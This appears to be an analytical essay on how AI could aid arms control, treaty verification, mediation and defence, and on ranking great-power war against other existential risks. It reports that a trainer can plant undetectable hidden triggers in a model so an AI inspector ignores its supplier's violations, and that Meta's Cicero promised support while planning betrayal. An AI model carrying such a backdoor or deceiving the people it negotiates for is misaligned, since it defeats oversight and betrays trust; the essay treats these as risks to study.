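In August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Russia's Arctic nuclear test site. The United States and Russia had both signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, and some American officials suspected that Russia had secretly conducted one. Further analysis placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site, and it was most likely an earthquake. Machine learning can help distinguish earthquakes from explosions. This is one of the better uses of AI in arms control, because false alarms like this one harm both sides.

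### Checking limits on AI development

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a country does with its AI chips. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a log of how it trained each model. Inspectors would choose chips at random and test whether the training described in the log could have produced the saved records. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could secretly amass a large stock.

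Random checks work well because large training runs need many chips. If a tenth of the chips in a data centre were secretly training a forbidden model, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them only 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9^50). But sampling chips in declared data centres cannot reveal undeclared ones, so the scheme depends on tracking chips, which becomes harder as China builds more of its own. A limit on computing power would also weaken whenever someone found a more efficient way to train a model.

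Inspectors might also learn too much. One proposed solution is to let an AI system examine a company's code and data, report only whether the company has broken the rules, and then delete what it saw. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed simpler machines for a similar purpose. These would show a green or red light to indicate whether a sealed container held weapons plutonium, without revealing the weapon's design. The equipment worked in demonstrations, but the governments never put it into regular use.

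An AI inspector would be much harder to trust than a light. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can give it a hidden trigger that no practical test of its answers will find. A country that supplied the inspecting model might therefore be able to make it ignore that country's own violations. Rivals could build the model together, or each use their own and compare the answers, but a human would then have to settle any disagreements.

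In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe call the overlap between civilian and military AI a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose trying to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI instead of limiting AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on standards for military systems, such as special hardware or watermarks that others could check. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including better government contracts and access to markets that would otherwise exclude them.

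Such a cartel might reassure a government that a rival's new data centre was not military. It would do less to restrain a race to superintelligence, since a civilian system could become dangerous without anyone adding a weapon to it. A state could also deceive its rivals by leaving the military label off.

### Promises that an AI would enforce

Verification can show that a state is keeping its promise today, but a rising power may break the promise once it is stronger. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. Nobody has shown how to do this between governments.

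In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two computer programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's code. Each program cooperates if the other's code matches its own and refuses otherwise. Neither owner gains by submitting a program that cheats, because the other program will detect the difference and refuse to cooperate. Governments could in theory apply this by giving AI systems control of something valuable and letting each other inspect the systems' instructions.

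The weakness is that the program a government shows its rival may not control what the government does. The government could run a different program, or send soldiers to switch off the one it showed. Modern AI systems are also much harder to read than the short programs in Tennenholtz's proof.

A deposit is easier to understand. Each state could hand over money or other assets to an AI system, which would give them to the other state if the first broke the agreement. But the deposit would have to be very large. In the earlier example of two states dividing $100 a year for ten years, the rising state could demand $830 of the last $900, because a war would be worth only $70 to its rival. That is $380 more than the $450 it would get from an equal split, so only a deposit above $380 would make it keep the bargain. A state that had become strong enough to dominate its rival might also be able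 to seize the deposit.

Binding promises can also make the world more dangerous because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, governments could use them for coercion. A government that could bind itself to share power could also bind itself to attack unless its rival gave in. If two governments did this at the same time, they might have no way to back down.

### Helping negotiators find a deal

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported tests of an AI mediator on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. One model drafted statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the draft with the broadest predicted support, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of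 the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points.

That result is real but modest. The participants had little reason to lie about their opinions, and none of them had to give up territory or explain the outcome to an army. Negotiators in a real dispute would exaggerate their demands if they expected the system to choose a middle position.

AI may at first be more useful for finding out what people outside the negotiations want. In 2020, United Nations mediators used software to hold an online discussion with about 1,000 Libyans during peace talks. The software grouped their answers so that the mediators could see which ideas had wide support. But large online discussions are an obvious target for fake participants, especially now that AI can write any number of convincing answers.

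A more ambitious mediator would ask each side privately for its lowest acceptable offer and tell them whether a deal was possible. This might help when both governments would accept a compromise but neither dares to suggest it first. No mediator, however intelligent, could make this work every time. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale between a buyer and a seller who keep their valuations secret, if both can walk away and nobody adds money from outside. This is because each can gain by misstating its valuation, and a procedure that removed this temptation would have to pay out more than it took in.

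Outside money can help support a peace agreement, as when the United States backed the 1979 treaty between Egypt and Israel with billions of dollars in aid to both countries. But it is hard to think of anyone rich enough to do the same for the United States and China.

Rivals would also need to trust the mediator with their secrets, but AI systems can already negotiate deceptively. In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Meta had tried to train it to be honest, but Peter Park and colleagues later found cases in which it had promised to support a player while planning a betrayal. Pruet and colleagues list how skilled AI will become at negotiation as an open question, and say this skill could improve diplomacy or contribute to one side's decisive advantage. An AI that negotiates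 very well for one government might get it a better deal without making peace more likely.

### Making attacks less effective

Defensive technology can help prevent war even when rivals don't trust each other. If an attack would achieve little, a state has less reason to launch one, and its target has less reason to attack first out of fear.

In a project for the US Defense Department, engineers rebuilt the computer of an unmanned helicopter around seL4, a small program mathematically proved to do what its designers specified. Hackers who controlled one part of the computer could not reach the flight controls. Few organisations have copied the approach because the proof took roughly 20 years of expert labour for about 9,000 lines of code. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce that work. A proved program can still fail if the specification is wrong, the hardware is faulty or someone tricks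 an employee into revealing a password.

Frelinger and Mueller apply a similar idea to national strategy in their April 2026 proposal, "AGI Rideout", which would protect the American AI industry and counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, and to leave future leaders more options, but they don't offer a plan to win the race or slow it.

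Rideout is based on the Cold War. Once both superpowers had weapons that could survive a first strike, each could more safely wait during a crisis. Similarly, a country with backup power, spare data centres and copies of its AI models in several places would have less to fear from sabotage, and a rival would have less reason to try it.

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues explains why protecting AI projects may deter attacks better than threatening retaliation. A state can discourage attacks by making them likely to fail, by threatening to retaliate or by offering its rival something to keep the peace. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, and a state may never find out who damaged its software. Rideout relies mainly on making attacks fail. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND researcher, Michael Mazarr, combines resilience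 with mutual restraint and reassurance. His approach requires more cooperation from the rival but could also slow the race.

The main gap in Rideout is loss of control over AI. Extra data centres and backup copies protect a country from a foreign attack, but they might make it harder to shut down an AI system that had escaped its developers. Some of the defences could also help an attacker. For instance, software that intercepts enemy drones can protect an invading army as well as a city.

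### Building the useful tools first

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people should speed up the most useful AI applications instead of waiting for them to appear. They describe three kinds: applications that would improve judgement, such as forecasting tools; applications that would help people coordinate, such as tools for negotiation and for verifying treaties; and applications that would target particular dangers, for example by automating AI safety research or detecting new pathogens.

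They suggest collecting the training data these tools need, designing the tools so that officials can use them, and reserving computing power for them. If AI progress is very fast, a verification system that arrives a year after the first superintelligence might be too late, so having it even a few months sooner could be valuable.

The argument is most convincing for tools that companies have little reason to build. Investors will pay for better forecasts, but hardly anyone will pay for software that checks compliance with a treaty that no country has signed. However, money alone won't make such tools acceptable to both sides. A tool for making secret, binding agreements could also help coup plotters as much as diplomats.

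### The US-China talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have put little in writing. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both commitments appear in the White House fact sheet and in the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The Chinese list also includes a commitment that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

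| | Written commitments | Statements by leaders and officials |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | An AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November; a channel for AI incidents; a future military memorandum on crisis communication | Trump was reluctant to add guardrails |
| November, Shenzhen | An action plan for "strategic stability", still to be written | A human should be involved in military decisions that use AI; AI should stay under human control; "joint guardrails" are necessary |

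The September agreement leaves important details unclear, including which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list calls it AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

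Before the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected more specific cooperation, with the two countries sharing methods for testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The best-known result of the meeting was instead a statement Bessent made on television afterwards. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

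According to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included that understanding. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xinhua's Russian-language account also reports that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control, but it presents this as his own view and doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Both countries could easily keep to it, since "involved" could mean little more than approving a machine's recommendation.

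Such statements need careful reading. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts of an earlier summit, in May, and found that both promised "strategic stability" but meant different things by it.

The incident channel is the most useful of these steps, if people answer it. Messages between the leaders took hours during the Cuban missile crisis, and afterwards the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, when the United States explained its fleet's movements so that the Soviet Union would not misread them. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in September but valued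 the new working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating.

Competition continued throughout. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What made past arms control possible

Past treaties worked best when each side could see what the other had. The first agreement to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles, in 1972, counted launchers rather than warheads, because satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. Both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

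Poor detection can also prevent an agreement. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check that suspicious tremors were not underground nuclear tests, but Khrushchev would accept only three. The two sides banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Better seismometers might have narrowed the disagreement. Good detection is the condition for arms control that AI is best placed to supply, by getting more information from sensors so that fewer inspections are needed.

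Rough equality between rivals also mattered. The Soviet Union agreed to limits once it had nearly caught up with the United States, whereas China still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. AI can't make rivals equal, and rapid AI progress could shift their relative strength faster.

Negotiators also had time. The United States and the Soviet Union began the START talks in 1982 and signed the treaty in 1991. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. At that speed, nine years of talks would span what would otherwise be 90 years of progress, and the limits could be useless before anyone signed them. AI could draft proposals and test their consequences much faster than diplomats can, but governments would still need time to consult their armed forces and win political support.

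Above all, leaders had to want an agreement. For decades Soviet leaders refused to let foreign inspectors examine their weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles by 1991. Inspections became possible because the Soviet leadership had changed, since inspectors needed no major invention to count missiles and watch them being destroyed.

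That treaty also shows the limits of detection. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it, five years of argument failed to settle the dispute, and the United States withdrew in 2019. AI might have found the missile sooner, but it would not have given Russia a reason to abandon it.

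## What this means for ranking existential risks

Which existential risks to work on first depends on how big each risk is, as well as on how much of it AI can remove. Removing a small share of a large risk can do more good than removing nearly all of a tiny one, so war could still rank above asteroids even if AI can do less about it.

### The ranking formula

A common way to compare problems is to multiply three factors: scale, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines them so that the units cancel:

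(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort / extra person) = good done / extra person

Suppose a risk is 1 per cent, 1,000 people work on it, and doubling their number would remove 2 per cent of it. One more person increases the effort by 0.1 per cent, and so removes about 0.002 per cent of the risk, or 0.00002 percentage points. If only 100 people worked on it, and doubling their number would still remove 2 per cent, one more person would remove ten times as much of the risk.

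Problems usually differ more in scale than in tractability. In 80,000 Hours' examples, eliminating the risks of nuclear war and pandemics would do a million times as much good as identifying every dangerous asteroid. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that a hundredfold difference in tractability is unusual unless, for example, nobody has a feasible plan for one of the problems.

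Great-power war may come close to that exception. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an essay on back-of-the-envelope calculations with this formula, warns that people may currently be able to work on only a small part of a huge problem. If people outside government could affect only a tenth of the danger of war, their calculation should use a tenth of the total risk as the problem's scale.

The result also depends on how broadly someone defines each problem. Malaria looks more promising than global health as a whole because it is one of the best parts of global health to work on. Similarly, finding asteroids is a narrow task that suits AI well, so comparing it with the whole of great-power war is unfair. A fairer comparison would be with preventing false alarms of a missile attack.

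### A small share of a large risk

The table compares how much AI might reduce natural risk and war risk. The figure for natural risk is Ord's estimate, and the low and high figures for war are the ends of 80,000 Hours' range. The share of each risk that AI removes is illustrative, since nobody has measured it.

| Source of risk | Risk this century | Share AI removes | Reduction, in percentage points | Share needed to match natural hazards |
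|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 0.01% | 90% | 0.009 | n/a |
| War, low estimate | 0.05% | 2% | 0.001 | 18% |
| War, middle figure | 1% | 2% | 0.02 | 0.9% |
| War, high estimate | 2% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.45% |

On the middle estimate of war risk, AI does more than twice as much good by removing 2 per cent of that risk as by removing 90 per cent of the natural risk. On the low estimate, the cut in natural risk does nine times as much good as the cut in war risk. To match the cut in natural risk, AI would have to remove between 0.45 and 18 per cent of the war risk, depending on the estimate used. The ranking therefore depends more on the size of the war risk than on fine judgements about what AI can do.

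AI could also make war more likely. If the war risk is 1 per cent, a relative increase of 2 per cent would add 0.02 percentage points, more than twice the amount by which AI would reduce the risk from natural hazards. A relative increase of 0.9 per cent would cancel that reduction. With the low estimate for war risk, cancelling it would take a relative increase of 18 per cent.

These estimates are very uncertain, but the high ones still matter. Someone who thinks the low and high estimates for war are equally likely to be right should use their average, which is about 1 per cent. Even a 21 per cent chance that the high estimate is right is enough to put war ahead of natural hazards in this example. The objection is that the ranking then depends on a guess with very little evidence behind it.

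Uncertainty about whether a policy helps at all is harder to deal with. 80,000 Hours points out that scholars of international relations disagree about basic questions such as when deterrence works. Larger nuclear arsenals, for instance, may make a great-power war less likely but more destructive. Suppose a policy has a 60 per cent chance of cutting a 1 per cent war risk by a fiftieth and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is 0.004 percentage points, which is less than AI achieves on natural hazards in the table.

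### What people should work on now

The table covers which risks AI will reduce, but someone choosing a career or making a grant needs to know where extra human effort does the most good now. A problem that AI will solve later may need less work today, so a risk that AI will greatly reduce can be a low priority for people now.

Natural hazards are the clearest case. Suppose an aligned superintelligence arrives in 20 years and removes the natural risk. Present work could then remove at most the risk from those 20 years, which is a fifth of this century's natural risk, or 0.002 percentage points. If there is only a 50 per cent chance of such a system arriving, present work could remove up to 0.006 points. This is a reason to do somewhat less about natural hazards, but not to abandon cheap precautions such as food stocks, which would also help after a nuclear war, and telescopes, which take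 years to build.

War risk also builds up over time, so the same argument would apply to it if AI were sure to end war. But AI is less likely to end war than to stop an asteroid, and the years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous because governments could fear being overtaken. If half of a 1 per cent war risk fell in those 20 years, the world would face 0.5 percentage points of risk before the system could help, 250 times as much as from natural hazards. A war could also make it harder to build the system safely. 80,000 Hours suggests asking whether AGI arriving within five years would make a problem larger or smaller. It would probably make asteroids a smaller problem, but it could easily make great-power war a larger one.

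### McAleese's calculation

If superintelligence could remove most other risks, there might be a case for building it quickly. Stephen McAleese's 2022 paper *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* weighs the risk of building it against the risk of waiting.

He started with a risk of 50 per cent and expected research to lower it by 1 percentage point a year. The 50 per cent is a compromise between the 90 per cent or more that he thought possible if nobody had worked on alignment and Ord's 10 per cent, which allows for much more work than people had done by 2022.

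Ord's estimates for the state risks total 0.32 per cent a century, so each year of delay adds about 0.003 percentage points of risk and removes about 300 times as much.

McAleese counted war only through Ord's estimate for nuclear weapons. Adding 80,000 Hours' highest estimate for war, 2 per cent a century, raises the risk from waiting by 0.02 percentage points a year. Engineered pandemics and other future technologies add about 8 per cent a century, or 0.08 points a year if the risk is spread evenly. With all of these included, and ignoring any overlap, a year's delay adds about 0.11 points of risk and removes 1 point. War therefore doesn't overturn the case for delay, although the ratio of risk removed to risk added falls from 300 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

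The conclusion depends much more on how fast alignment research reduces the risk. McAleese expected steady progress because more researchers, working on systems more like the ones that pose the risk, would make up for the easy problems running out. But cutting the risk from 2 per cent to 1 may be much harder than cutting it from 50 to 49. If each year of work instead removed 2 per cent of the remaining risk, the first year would still cut it from 50 to 49 per cent. Waiting would remain worthwhile for more than a century, until the risk had fallen to about 5 per cent. Either way, a delay of a few years looks good. McAleese advised against waiting for centuries, because other dangerous technologies might arrive first.

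He also assumed that an aligned superintelligence would end almost all other risks. That is doubtful for war, and it makes waiting look more harmful than it may be. If the system only halved the other risks, a year's delay would do about half as much harm.

The calculation's biggest weakness is that a delay may not produce a year of useful research. If only one country waits, its rival may finish first. McAleese also worried that computers would get cheaper during a delay, so that small teams without safety staff could join the race. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a narrower lead could raise the risk of disaster by 20 percentage points, enough to cancel 20 years of McAleese's steady progress. The calculation therefore supports a delay that rivals share and can check, but is a much weaker guide to one country slowing down alone.

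The case for waiting also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless it kills everyone. Building it at once is then better for them than never building it if the risk that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

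In Bostrom's model, if safety improves over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. An early launch is best if progress is very fast, because the danger soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. McAleese's figures show how much the answer depends on whether future generations count. A year's research raises the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent, a relative gain of 2 per cent. But if people have 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying each year, 2.5 per cent of them die during that year. The actual death rate is below 1 per cent a year, so this simple model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Even so, the case for a delay of many decades depends mainly on the value of future generations.

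### Counting war once

War can rank at the bottom or the top of a list of existential risks, depending on which of its effects someone counts. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at 0.01 per cent over the next 100 years, the same as Ord's figure for natural hazards. If AI removed 2 per cent of that risk, the gain would be 0.0002 percentage points, far below the 0.009 points for natural hazards. Ord's guess for war as a risk factor is about 1.7 percentage points, because it includes the ways war makes AI, pandemics and other dangers worse. Removing 2 per cent of that would gain 0.034 points, almost four times the gain for natural hazards.

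The wider figure is better for judging efforts to keep the peace, since they should get credit for all the harm they prevent. But most of the 1.7 points is already counted in other rows of Ord's table, so adding it to his total of 1 in 6 would count the same catastrophes twice.

Suppose the risk from AI is 10 percentage points, and 1 of those exists only because great powers might fight. Ending the danger of war would remove 1 point, and an alignment method that halved the risk from AI would remove 5. Doing both would remove 5.5 points, not 6, because ending the danger of war would leave only 9 points for the alignment method to halve. This overlap matters when adding up what a portfolio of projects would achieve, but not when choosing between these two. Adding up separate entries for great-power war, AI races and loss of control can also count the same risk more than once, because a single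 catastrophe could involve all three.

A ranking can also count the same weakness against a problem twice. Someone might rank war prevention lower because thousands of diplomats already work on it, then lower it again because those diplomats have already done the easy things. The formula avoids this double counting. To use it, we first estimate how much of the remaining problem would be solved by doubling the effort, and then estimate how many people that doubling would require.

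### How 80,000 Hours and funders rank war

80,000 Hours ranks great-power war below loss of control of AI, people using AI to seize power, pandemics, and a group of newer problems that are mostly related to AI. Great-power war ranks above factory farming, global health and climate change. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are not on the main list. *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) explains that 80,000 Hours merged nuclear weapons into great-power conflict because nuclear war is a major part of what makes such a conflict dangerous. The merger also avoids listing the same war twice. The organisation is "pretty sure" that its exact order is wrong in some ways.

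In its profile of great-power conflict, 80,000 Hours guesses that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. Less conflict would reduce five kinds of risk at once: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future weapons. Dividing ten by five leaves work on conflict about two times less effective, which is probably why 80,000 Hours advises people to choose it only if they would be at least two or three times more effective there. But that calculation assumes the five risks are equally large. If most of the danger comes from AI, reducing the other four adds little, and working on AI directly looks better.

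Great-power war also ranks lower because many people already work on it. According to the profile, about 13,000 people work on its most relevant parts. This estimate assumes that 250,000 American officials and 10,000 researchers work on related subjects, and that 5 per cent of their effort is relevant. If the true share were 1 per cent, the total would be 2,600. Including other countries could double or triple the total.

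The profile compares its 13,000 people working on war with an earlier estimate of 400 working on existential risks from AI. On those figures, one more person would add 33 times as much, in percentage terms, to the effort on AI as to the effort on war. But the field of AI risk has grown, and 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* now estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, which reduces the ratio to 13. Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours gives a looser limit of fewer than 10,000 people working on all AI risks, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3. War is probably still the more crowded field, but perhaps not by much.

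Large funders differ in how much attention they give to war. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, does most of its work on catastrophic risks through one fund for AI and another for biosecurity. A third fund, described in its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, has given more than $400 million to research, training and other work outside those two areas. None of the three funds is mainly about great-power war.

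Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, centres its programme on rivalry between great powers. According to its *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, donors contributed $10.8 million to the programme in 2025. Its grants included $250,000 towards a new unofficial dialogue between American, Russian and Chinese experts, and $400,000 for research on how to stop a nuclear war after it has started. Governments spend vastly more on defence and diplomacy, but few may pay for work like this.

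A crowded field can still contain a few neglected projects, so both views could be right. Even so, Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* calls tractability "the biggest concern", since states have strong reasons to compete. 80,000 Hours also considers the problem difficult, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Stephen Clare has written about great-power conflict for both organisations.

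### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether reducing existential risk is as valuable as these rankings assume. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the higher the risk, the less there is to gain by reducing it, unless the danger is temporary.

His simplest model gives each century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, because humanity probably won't last long. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999 centuries.

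Surviving this century is worth v/r, the value of this century plus everything expected afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f lowers it by fr, so the gain is fr × v/r, or fv. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. This could still be a great deal of good, but it is far less than the astronomical value people often claim. An action that lowered the risk by a trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

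Cutting a risk of 20 per cent per century by a tenth is worth less than the present century, even under two more optimistic assumptions. If each century is more valuable than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. If all centuries are equally valuable but the risk is cut by a tenth in every century from now on, the reduction is worth five-ninths of a century.

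Reducing risk this century is worth much more if humanity is in what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", a period of high risk followed by low risk. Suppose risk is 20 per cent a century during this period and 0.1 per cent afterwards. If the period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If it lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 of a century, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety. Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass quickly, since new technologies could bring new risks.

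Thorstad's argument matters more for comparing existential risks with poverty or disease than for comparing them with each other. In his simplest model, cutting war risk this century by one percentage point is worth the same as cutting natural risk by one point. One kind of progress can be worth more if it lasts longer. For example, a catalogue of asteroids would remain useful for centuries, whereas a new leader could undo a treaty within months.

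*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives an economic reason to expect the danger to pass. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should be willing to spend more on safety. In the model, the most society can consume equals its level of technology, A. Society consumes a fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where α and β determine how strongly the risk depends on technology and on the fraction consumed.

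Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and society still consumes everything it can, the risk doubles. If society consumes only 71 per cent of the maximum, the risk stays the same and people still consume 41 per cent more than before. Consuming a smaller share than that would reduce the risk.

The model has a single planner making this choice for everyone, so it poorly describes great-power rivalry. A government that gives up some military advantage for safety makes that sacrifice alone, but its rivals also become safer. Thorstad makes a similar objection to an earlier version of the argument, saying that countries tend to spend too little on safety that benefits the whole world.

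Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that faster technological progress can lower the total risk by shortening the time spent in dangerous conditions. If the risk were 0.1 per cent a year, getting through the dangerous period in 50 years instead of 100 would cut the total from about 10 to 5 per cent. But they find no general rule for risks from inventing something new. Building superintelligence earlier doesn't reduce the danger of building it if the attempt is just as risky whenever it happens.

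Thorstad defers one important argument, that AI itself might end the time of perils. The same hope makes it reasonable to leave some natural hazards for later. If an aligned superintelligence would soon deal with asteroids and most other dangers, the perilous period could be short, and preventing a war before then would be extremely valuable. Someone who doubts that AI will make the world so safe should give less weight to the distant future, but also has less reason to put off work on natural hazards.

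Preventing a great-power war would be important even if Thorstad is right, because many people alive today could die in one. A nuclear war that starved 5 billion people would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually recovered. A ranking based only on existential risk would therefore count those deaths only if they made a later existential catastrophe more likely.
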